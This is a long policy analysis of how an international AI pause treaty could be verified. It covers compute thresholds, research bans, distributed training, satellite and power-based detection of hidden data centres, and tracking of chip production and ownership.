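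Negotiators could begin with the warning time they want, as those who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did, and work back to the models and chips they can allow. For a given warning time, permitting stronger models would mean allowing fewer chips. Physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI.

Destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time most. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. They decided against destroying the chips because they consider monitoring feasible and want people to keep the benefits of existing models.

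Other states may be unable to undo a successful breakout. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. That fits on a single ordinary disk, so no inspector could confirm that a government had deleted every copy. This is part of his argument for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model.

### Lowering the thresholds

The simplest response to better algorithms is to lower the compute limits as fast as the algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold for banned training runs would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²³ after two years and would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² after a little over four. The agency would have to lower the monitoring threshold as well. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would work out how fast to lower the limits partly by testing models trained in the range where runs need approval.

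The cluster cap would have to shrink too. At 3× a year, a cap of 16 chips becomes five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. At 16× a year, the cap falls to a single H100 after one year. People who had bought their chips legally would have to hand them over to a monitored site. Eventually even consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

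In the forum post *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, which announces their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that every policy may have a breakdown point, a training run size below which governments can no longer enforce it. Lower thresholds buy time but bring a treaty closer to that point, and they cannot hold indefinitely while algorithms keep improving.

### Limits on post-training and inference

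A threshold for pretraining, the first training run, also misses capability that developers add later. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that the main AI laws assumed that models improve through larger pretraining runs. Companies had meanwhile begun to build reasoning models, which do better when they use more computing on each answer. When Caputo wrote, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and he acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining had reached a limit. Either way, the FLOP in a model's training run understates what the model can do if it improves by working longer on a problem.

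The draft by Scher and colleagues covers part of this gap. Its definition of training includes any process that changes a model's weights, such as reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error form of post-training. Prompting changes no weights, so the list of approved training methods does not apply to it. The research ban covers inference algorithms, but the draft sets no general cap on the amount of inference.

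Whether the treaty needs rules on inference depends on the models that exist when it begins. Barnett observes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, that inference may be feasible only on big clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. A model that was dangerous on a few chips would be much harder to monitor. Inspectors would have to search the work on those chips for forbidden uses or confirm that they ran only approved models, at small sites as well as large ones.

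Scher and colleagues allowed inference on existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgment may already be out of date. In his 2026 paper, Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. People could then use permitted models to do research that the treaty forbids.

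### Restrictions on research

The remaining answer is to slow the erosion itself. Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose models
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
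- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty's technical agency would divide this research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. States would have to prevent prohibited research on their territory and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

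Article IX sets out how to check for forbidden research. Each state would have a domestic agency keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, impose penalties, and receive reports from people who discover something forbidden by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers from any member state, and the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The treaty's agency could also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in organisations whose legal work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research.

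Scher has since listed 28 possible measures and ranked them by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. He ranks whistleblowers first among the measures against secret projects. His model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. MIRI says whistleblower protection is easy to introduce because it requires no new technology.

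For known AI companies, Scher's first choice is an AI program that reads all their code and reports only possible violations, which would keep trade secrets from foreign inspectors. The inspectors would still need to know that the program had read all the code and that nobody had manipulated it. Another measure is to test a company's models for improvements that its declared methods cannot explain. Scher also includes polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they work for screening. He says that some of the 28 measures are not ready for use and that some may prove undesirable.

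The strongest practical argument against a research ban is that much of the research needs very little hardware. An earlier study by Barnett, which Scher cites, traced the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced around half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s at 50 percent utilisation could do that much computation in three days, and the treaty would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But people in the industry say that ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in larger ones, so a secret project would probably need more chips to find out which of its ideas were worth using.

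Keeping track of the researchers would be difficult too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Barnett warns that inspectors could lose track of any who moved to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of a classified research programme. Interviews would be of little use if AI systems did most of the research. Scher notes that copies of an AI system are much harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring the copies intrusively raises fewer legal and moral objections.

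Another objection is that the ban would limit freedom of inquiry. Whether a result would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence is a matter of judgment, and the agency could change the boundary after researchers had begun their work. American courts have never settled whether the government may treat information that private citizens produce as secret from the moment they create it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend the ban only as a necessity.

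The research ban could be useful even if some people evaded it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would stretch the 5.7 years in the table to 57, and the 2.2 years to 22. Nobody has shown that progress is proportional to effort, and automated research could replace much of the human work. Even so, the potential for such long delays is why drafters who want a pause of decades insist on a research ban despite its drawbacks. A ban is much less necessary for a pause of a year or two.

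### Training spread over many sites

The cluster cap works only if a large run needs many chips in one place. Developers normally put them together because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but newer training methods require far less communication. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which the work runs across several clusters, from decentralised training, in which community members contribute computing. Either can make a run harder to detect and shut down.

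Start-ups have already used decentralised methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The largest models have many times more weights. The paper warns that if these methods continue to scale, frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips that work together over a network count as one cluster wherever they are. But the owner of a small site could deny that its chips were part of a larger cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a memory limit. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to register even if its chips were slow enough to stay under the speed limit. This reduces the number of chips that an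 evader can keep at each unregistered site.

MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The operation would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who could report it. These estimates are best treated as preliminary because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested scales, and they appeared in a summary before the full research report. Better distributed training methods could make them obsolete, which is why the research ban covers this area.

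If the memory limit proved insufficient, governments could lower the cluster cap further, but this would require more intrusive searches. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though he thinks competent adversaries might evade detection.

### Where dangerous capability begins

These calculations can estimate how long a run would take or when a threshold will become outdated, but not how much training makes a model dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts its reasoning for the 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP thresholds from "fundamental uncertainty" about that amount.

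*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the Canadian AI company Cohere, distinguishes two ways in which FLOP is an indirect measure of danger. First, a model's capability depends on data and algorithms as well as computing. Second, capability does not determine risk, since the same model is more dangerous if anyone can download and modify it than if a company supervises its use.

Researchers can forecast some results of training. Caputo explains that a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as computing and data increase, and that lower error correlates with better performance on many practical tasks. But models sometimes show abilities that nobody predicted.

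No model has yet caused a catastrophe, which suggests that training runs of past sizes, with past methods, were not catastrophic in themselves. This is weaker evidence about what the same models could do after more post-training, or about new models of the same size with better algorithms.

How long a fixed ban works depends as much on the compute a dangerous model requires today as on how fast that requirement falls. If the model requires 10²⁵ FLOP today and the requirement falls 3× a year, a ban at 10²⁴ prevents legal training runs from producing it for about two years. If it requires 10²⁸ FLOP, the ban works for more than eight years. At 16× a year, these periods shrink to ten months and a little over three years. The agency's tests of newly trained models would provide little evidence about which starting figure is right, because those models would all be trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

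## Remote observation of hidden data centres by satellite, heat and electricity

Even after most owners had declared their chips, inspectors would have to search for chips held outside monitored sites in numbers above the cluster cap. A large data centre is difficult to hide because it uses a great deal of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Observers can look for the building, the electricity use or the heat from a distance, and their chances of finding a site depend mostly on its size.

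### What each method measures

Most published work uses ordinary satellite photographs. The research organisation Epoch AI surveys AI data centres, and its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation connecting it to the grid. To recognise this equipment, an analyst needs images in which each pixel covers at most about 50 centimetres of ground, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Clouds can block the view, and no photograph of a finished building shows the chips inside.

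*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes satellites among national technical means, the methods a state can use without the other side's consent. Commercial images cost between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost over $140 million, which a government could afford but few research groups could.

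Thermal sensors measure infrared light, which all warm objects emit. Wasil and colleagues consider them especially promising for finding concealed sites because the heat is hard to mask. They can also show whether a finished site is running, which ordinary photographs rarely do. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published an image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that shows its cooling systems and substations at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and bitcoin mines turn electricity into heat much as AI data centres do, so an inspector who found such a heat source would still have to establish what the computers were for. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imagery as a subject for future research, and a single image from a vendor does not show how many data centres a thermal search would find.

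Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. In spring 2025, a commissioned flight over xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis photographed 35 gas turbines, although permits covered only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. A foreign government can close its airspace to survey flights, so they require either its consent or a covert mission.

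Electricity records reveal a data centre by its high load, which hardly changes between day and night, unlike that of most commercial buildings. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring as a national technical means, because a state might obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that the electricity company has to cooperate. They are probably right about regular access to reliable records, so in practice the other state would have to consent. States may agree to this more readily than to other measures, since Scher and colleagues expect them to regard electricity data as less sensitive than most intelligence.

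Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, is less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the heavy traffic between the chips in a training run stays on the site's internal network. External traffic, such as downloads of training data, is modest and irregular. Ground sensors could detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from the equipment, but somebody has to place them near the building. They could help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, including an underground one, but could not be used to search a whole country.

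### Tests on known data centres

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that detects whether a satellite image shows a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts (MW), roughly enough for 10,000 H100s. It missed the only four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The notes to the sample describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

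This is good evidence that a program can recognise large sites, but it does not establish the smallest size it can recognise. The sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Missing all four small sites also does not rule out a fair detection rate for sites of that size, because a program that found half of them would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

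Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total number of sites in the sample or say how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. In a real search, if a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand extra sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

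Epoch AI's survey relies on human analysts, who usually begin with a lead from a company announcement, a news report, social media or an existing database. In one case, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of cleared land with new buildings, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Local permits often give further details, such as the number and size of the backup generators.

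The analysts then estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment:

power for computing = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A data centre's cooling capacity includes an overhead for heat from sources other than the computers. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute, equivalent to about 212 MW. Estimates are not always this close. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its figures for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and it once calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site because it had misidentified the type of cooling.

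Epoch AI's survey at first covered 13 of the largest American sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten credit it with locating 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the survey covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. It now lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing. The 15 percent figure therefore probably reflected how much work the researchers had done more than how many sites they could have found. The remaining 54 percent is not necessarily hard to find either, because Epoch AI prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

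The survey gives treaty inspectors limited reassurance, partly because most of its sites are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and many local governments publish permits online. Epoch AI warns that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any of its sources, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. Clymer's program began to miss sites at a tenth of that size. A program may recognise a 20 MW data centre if given the right image, but without a lead, people might not look there. The usual signs can also be absent for ordinary commercial reasons. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious cooling fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of chips.

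Analysts can study sites in China too. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* added a report on Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It put the site's computing capacity at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, a newer xAI site in Tennessee. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so the Huawei site would have nearly 80,000. But Epoch AI already knew who owned the Huawei site, and a treaty's inspectors would be looking for sites with no known owner.

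The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical about searching without leads. In its report, it considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding even very large data centres this way, because the buildings may look too generic. It also describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present", which seems to conflict with Clymer's result. The conflict may be smaller than it first appears, because Clymer's program had to classify sites of known capacity, whereas a national search would have to pick out a few sites among a vast number of other buildings.

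Satellites are better at following construction. In April 2025, Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Satellite images examined by the Federation of American Scientists show that the foundations were still unfinished earlier that month, and that the steelwork neared completion only around August. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so analysts would have many chances to notice a large new site before any training began there. They could also search archived images for signs of earlier construction. Neither approach would help much in finding chips installed in an existing building.

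### How the signs fade at smaller sizes

The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how each sign weakens as a site gets smaller. The power draw in the first row is scaled up from their figure for 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the data-centre counts are worldwide estimates by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim from 2023.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Typical cooling equipment | Similar sites |
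|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | large outdoor plant | other very large data centres and heavy industry |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus cryptocurrency mines and factories |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | millions of commercial customers in the United States alone |

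A building with 10,000 H100s can be as small as 2,000 square metres, but it has to get rid of 10 MW of heat. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

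A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is small enough to do without cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground like those that cool hospitals and offices. About 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers, which leaves 30,000 candidates for every million buildings. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container. Its outdoor cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of American commercial buildings, so even a very sharp aerial photograph would show nothing distinctive.

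Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. An electricity company would notice a steady load of 10 MW, but it could not tell from the load alone that the customer was training AI. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Cold-storage warehouses and large supermarkets also have loads of around 1 MW, and a load of 0.1 MW is unremarkable. Satellite images and electricity records are more useful together, because a building that looks ordinary may use far too much power for its apparent purpose.

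These limits depend on power, and newer chips do more computing per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 draws 946 MW for its 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold almost 12,000 H100-equivalents, and that number will rise as chips improve.

### Owners who try to hide

These figures all assume that the owner is not trying to hide anything. If owners actively conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but they give no probabilities.

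The uncertainty is so wide partly because remote observers have to infer the presence of chips from cooling equipment, heat or power use, and an owner who knows which signs they look for can try to change those signs. Deception can also make different methods miss the same sites. Suppose satellite images and electricity records each miss 20 percent of sites. A search that uses both will miss only 4 percent if the misses are independent, but it may still miss nearly 20 percent if the same precautions defeat both methods.

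Analysts are slow to correct such errors because they rarely learn about the sites they missed. The public studies all used open sources, and none tested its methods against a state determined to hide a site. Intelligence agencies have secret sources and better satellites, so they may do considerably better, but the available evidence is not enough to tell how much better. Hiding a site also takes money and time, and it increases the number of people who know there is something to hide.

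### What an undetected site could train

Whether a missed site matters depends on the treaty's threshold. At 50 percent utilisation, a site with 10,000 H100s performs:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5 = 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in about 2.3 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of a recent frontier run, would take about 3.2 years. The table shows the same calculation for other cluster sizes, with the deadlines by which Scher and colleagues would require each one to be registered.

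| H100s at the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 116 days | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years | day 10 |
| 100 | 7.6 months | 317 years | day 100 |
| 16 | 4 years | 1,980 years | year 2 |

Remote observation therefore works much better for enforcing a high threshold than a low one. Suppose satellites can detect every site with more than 10,000 H100s but nothing smaller. If training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP were banned, as *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan propose, the largest undetected site would need more than six years to complete a forbidden run. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, that site could complete one every 2.3 days, and an undetected site with only 100 H100s could complete one within eight months. The 10²³ FLOP limit for post-training is even harder to enforce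 this way, since 1,000 H100s could reach it in 2.3 days.

The advantage of a high threshold shrinks as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, after two years the 10,000 H100s could match today's frontier run in about four months instead of 3.2 years. Satellites would then have to find much smaller sites to give the same protection.

### People who know about a site

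People might supply some of the information that satellites cannot. Technicians, hardware sellers and often AI researchers help build and run a data centre, and any of them might reveal an undeclared site. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments offer them money, legal support, job protection and secure ways to report anonymously, including across borders. They cite an American case from 2016, in which three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

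Someone who exposed a secret government project would run much greater risks than those informants did, and might have no way to contact a foreign inspector. Wasil and colleagues recognise that a determined state could block such contact, so they suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, for example in semi-structured interviews. Unlike whistleblowing, these meetings would require the host state's consent.

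Employment records could provide another lead. If several experienced AI researchers left their companies and none appeared in a new job, inspectors might suspect a secret project, though they would still have to find it. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include this kind of monitoring, while five include protection for whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every size from 16 H100-equivalents to 100,000. They reason that states would adopt a treaty only if concern about AI were widespread, and that even a carefully divided secret project would involve many people. This is plausible for a large site but seems too optimistic for 16 H100s, which fit into two servers and which very few people need to know about. Koopmanschap and Barten make the more general point that smaller sites employ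 fewer people and leave fewer traces. Neither paper has data on how often insiders would report a hidden AI site, so these ratings are informed guesses.

### A search that starts with the largest sites

An appendix to the draft by Scher and colleagues combines these methods into a search plan. Before the treaty began, each government would have located its own country's clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and states would have used their intelligence services to learn about each other's sites. On the first day, national authorities and international inspectors would go to data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to start monitoring them, while aircraft watched for attempts to move chips out. The authorities would register clusters above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, and would have two years to find the rest. Most AI chips are in a few large facilities,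 so the plan should cover most chips early, even though it would reach most clusters later.

Each deadline after the first day falls at about the time when the smallest clusters it covers could finish a forbidden run. With the 8-bit arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days and 100 would take 117 days, half the times in the table. Larger clusters with the same deadline could finish well before it. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would need only 2.3 days, but the authorities might not register it until the tenth day. A cluster of 500 would need 23 days, but they might not register it until the hundredth. A cluster of 100,000 would need less than three hours. For clusters above 1,000 H100s, the plan therefore depends on governments knowing the locations beforehand.

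Governments would use different methods to search their own territory and to check other countries'. At home, Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful for finding sites as small as 100 H100-equivalents, and they also propose that undercover officers pose as buyers or sellers of chips. Abroad, such undercover operations would violate another state's sovereignty, and interviews would mostly serve as spot checks. Electricity monitoring is only somewhat useful at home, where the authorities have better sources, but very useful for checking large sites in other countries. Inspectors would visit places with unusually high power use, such as aluminium smelters and desalination plants, to confirm what they were.

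For both purposes, Scher and colleagues rate satellites and aircraft as very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100 or fewer. They rate electricity monitoring as of no use at 1,000 or fewer. After the first hundred days, the international search would concentrate on secret state projects. To find a foreign government's cluster of 100 chips, it would depend mainly on whistleblowers, black-market intelligence, sales records that trace chips to their buyers, and the government's declarations, and inspections would follow up any suspicion.

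## Chip production and ownership records, and plans to cap or end production

Small data centres are hard to find by satellite, but manufacturing and purchase records can help trace the chips inside them. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory to a registered site, and use sales records to work out who owns the chips already sold. A treaty could also limit how many chips factories make, or allow only chips that are impractical for training new models.

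### Control points in the supply chain

Very few companies can carry out certain stages of making an AI chip. A government with authority over one of these companies can count or stop everything that passes through that stage.

| Stage | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic | Japan, Germany |
| Mirrors for lithography machines | Zeiss | Germany |
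| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many processors at once. A lithography machine prints the circuits on it with light. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips, and packaging joins these stacks to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten report that no other company yet matches TSMC's packaging in scale or yield (the share of chips that work).

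EUV machines would be very hard to smuggle. Each costs about $200 million, according to *building the pause button*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, notes that one machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. But a ban on selling the machines would reduce chip production only slowly, because factories could keep using the ones they have. Today's leading AI chips each need new memory and packaging, so stopping either of those stages would take effect much sooner. PauseAI also says that EUV machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Using these would be faster still but would also halt production of processors for phones and ordinary computers.

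A government might instead try to build a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today for frontier AI chips because the factory would be too large and complex. Building one secretly would become easier if a treaty's threshold fell so far that simpler chips mattered, though the factory would still be easier to find than the small data centres inspectors would then be looking for. Barnett raises the possibility of a new manufacturing method that doesn't need huge factories, but thinks it unlikely in the near term because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

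China is the most likely place for a second supply chain. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that China has probably come closest to making everything domestically, because the United States and its allies have shut it out of parts of the existing chain. It can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, already produces AI processors for Huawei on older machines, so a treaty that monitored only TSMC would miss them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. If that rule opened Chinese factories to American inspectors, China would probably want access to TSMC in return. Taiwan might well refuse, since China claims Taiwan as its own territory.

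### Following a chip from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten would track every new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. In practice, the procedure might work like this:

1. Inspectors at the fabrication plant count the wafers and the processors cut from them.
2. The plant tests each processor. Inspectors watch it destroy the faulty ones, and each working processor receives an identity that is hard to forge.
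3. At the packaging plant, inspectors compare the number of finished chips with the processors and memory stacks delivered.
4. The seller ships the chips to a registered site. The authorities refuse any other transfer unless the buyer can justify an exception.
5. Staff at the site confirm that the chips have arrived, and the registry records where they are. It also records later moves, repairs and scrapping.

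Counting chips and their components at several companies makes it harder to report false totals. Suppose that each chip needs five memory stacks and that memory makers report delivering 500,000 stacks to a packaging plant. If the plant reports only 90,000 finished chips, it has to account for the other 50,000 stacks, enough for 10,000 more chips. To hide those chips, the plant would have to get the memory makers to falsify their records too, or claim convincingly that the stacks were defective.

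If the world's factories made ten million chips a year and the records were 99.9 percent accurate, 10,000 chips a year could still go missing. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would be enough to exceed a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within days, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly.

Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without inspections, the registry would depend on the companies' own figures. Companies' figures are usually reliable when they have no reason to lie, but under a treaty, a company's own government might order it to report false ones.

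### What ownership records show

For chips already sold, analysts have to work out ownership from company accounts and sales figures. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed a further 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

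Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, but a small fraction of them would be enough for a secret project. The figures in the table apply if the hidden chips are as fast as H100s, run at 50 percent utilisation, and are all used for one project.

| Share of the 3.36 million that is hidden | Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 3,360 | 7 days | 9.4 years |
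| 1 percent | 33,600 | 17 hours | 11 months |
| 10 percent | 336,000 | 1.7 hours | 34 days |

Inspectors would therefore have to account for about 99 percent of the remainder to rule out a secret frontier training run within a year, and for nearly all of it to enforce the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

The number of hidden chips could also exceed 3.36 million. Sales records identify the buyer but not necessarily where the chips are kept, so a company could move some of its known chips to an undeclared site. The 1.12 million chips attributed to China pose a similar problem, because the Chinese government is one of the parties inspectors would be checking. If all of them were as fast as H100s, which many probably are not, they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. Any factory output missing from the original count would add to the total.

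Chip owners also don't always control how their chips are used, because cloud companies rent out many of the chips they own. The customer who decides what a chip does may not appear in any sales record. Epoch AI introduced an "AI Chip Users Explorer" on 9 September 2026, according to the references of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

Governments could trace more chips than outside analysts can, because they have access to tax and customs records. Fithian expects almost every legitimate business to report its chips to the tax authorities, because one that didn't report a $10 million computer purchase would lose large tax savings. This argument is persuasive for American companies, but it doesn't apply to government agencies, which pay no such taxes, or to smuggled chips, which Barnett notes may have no formal records. Barnett also warns that governments expecting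 a treaty might stockpile chips before it began, and might refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres. For these reasons he considers tracking new production much easier than finding chips already sold.

Even complete records would show only how many chips exist, who bought them and where they were delivered, not whether the chips are used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The usual solution is to monitor the registered sites, but treaty drafters could also change which chips exist.

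### Export controls, caps and limits on building

The measures that act on supply differ in what they do to the world's stock of AI chips.

| Measure | Effect on the stock | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | change who gets the chips | smuggling and domestic production |
| Production tracking | none | chips sold before tracking began |
| Production cap | slows or stops growth | faster chips, if the cap counts units |
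| Limits on data centres | slow growth where they apply | new chips in old buildings, construction abroad |
| Halt | stops growth | the existing stock |

Of these instruments, only export controls have been in use for several years. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China from October 2022, then extended the restrictions to other countries that might pass the goods on to China. In January 2025, the US government published a framework that sorted countries into three tiers, but it later withdrew the framework.

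Despite these controls, Chinese models have consistently stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones, according to Mint's opinion column *Data-centre slowdown*, which predicts that this will continue unless the United States denies China the most advanced chips more effectively. The lag is weak evidence about the controls' effect, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them.

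Under a treaty that included both the United States and China, export controls would instead keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that had not joined. Koopmanschap and Barten propose refusing such transfers by default. But controls also encourage excluded countries to build their own factories, and Barnett warns that new production would become substantially harder to track if the supply chain spread out. The longer the United States keeps China out of the existing supply chain, the harder a later treaty could be to enforce. An early treaty could offer access to foreign chips in exchange for inspections.

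A production cap would limit the growth of computing power, which tracking alone does not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, even if nobody had broken the rules before it began. If a government expelled the inspectors from a monitored site with 100,000 H100s, the site would need 116 days for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the site doubled its computing power every year, after three years it would need only about two weeks, leaving other governments an eighth of the time to respond.

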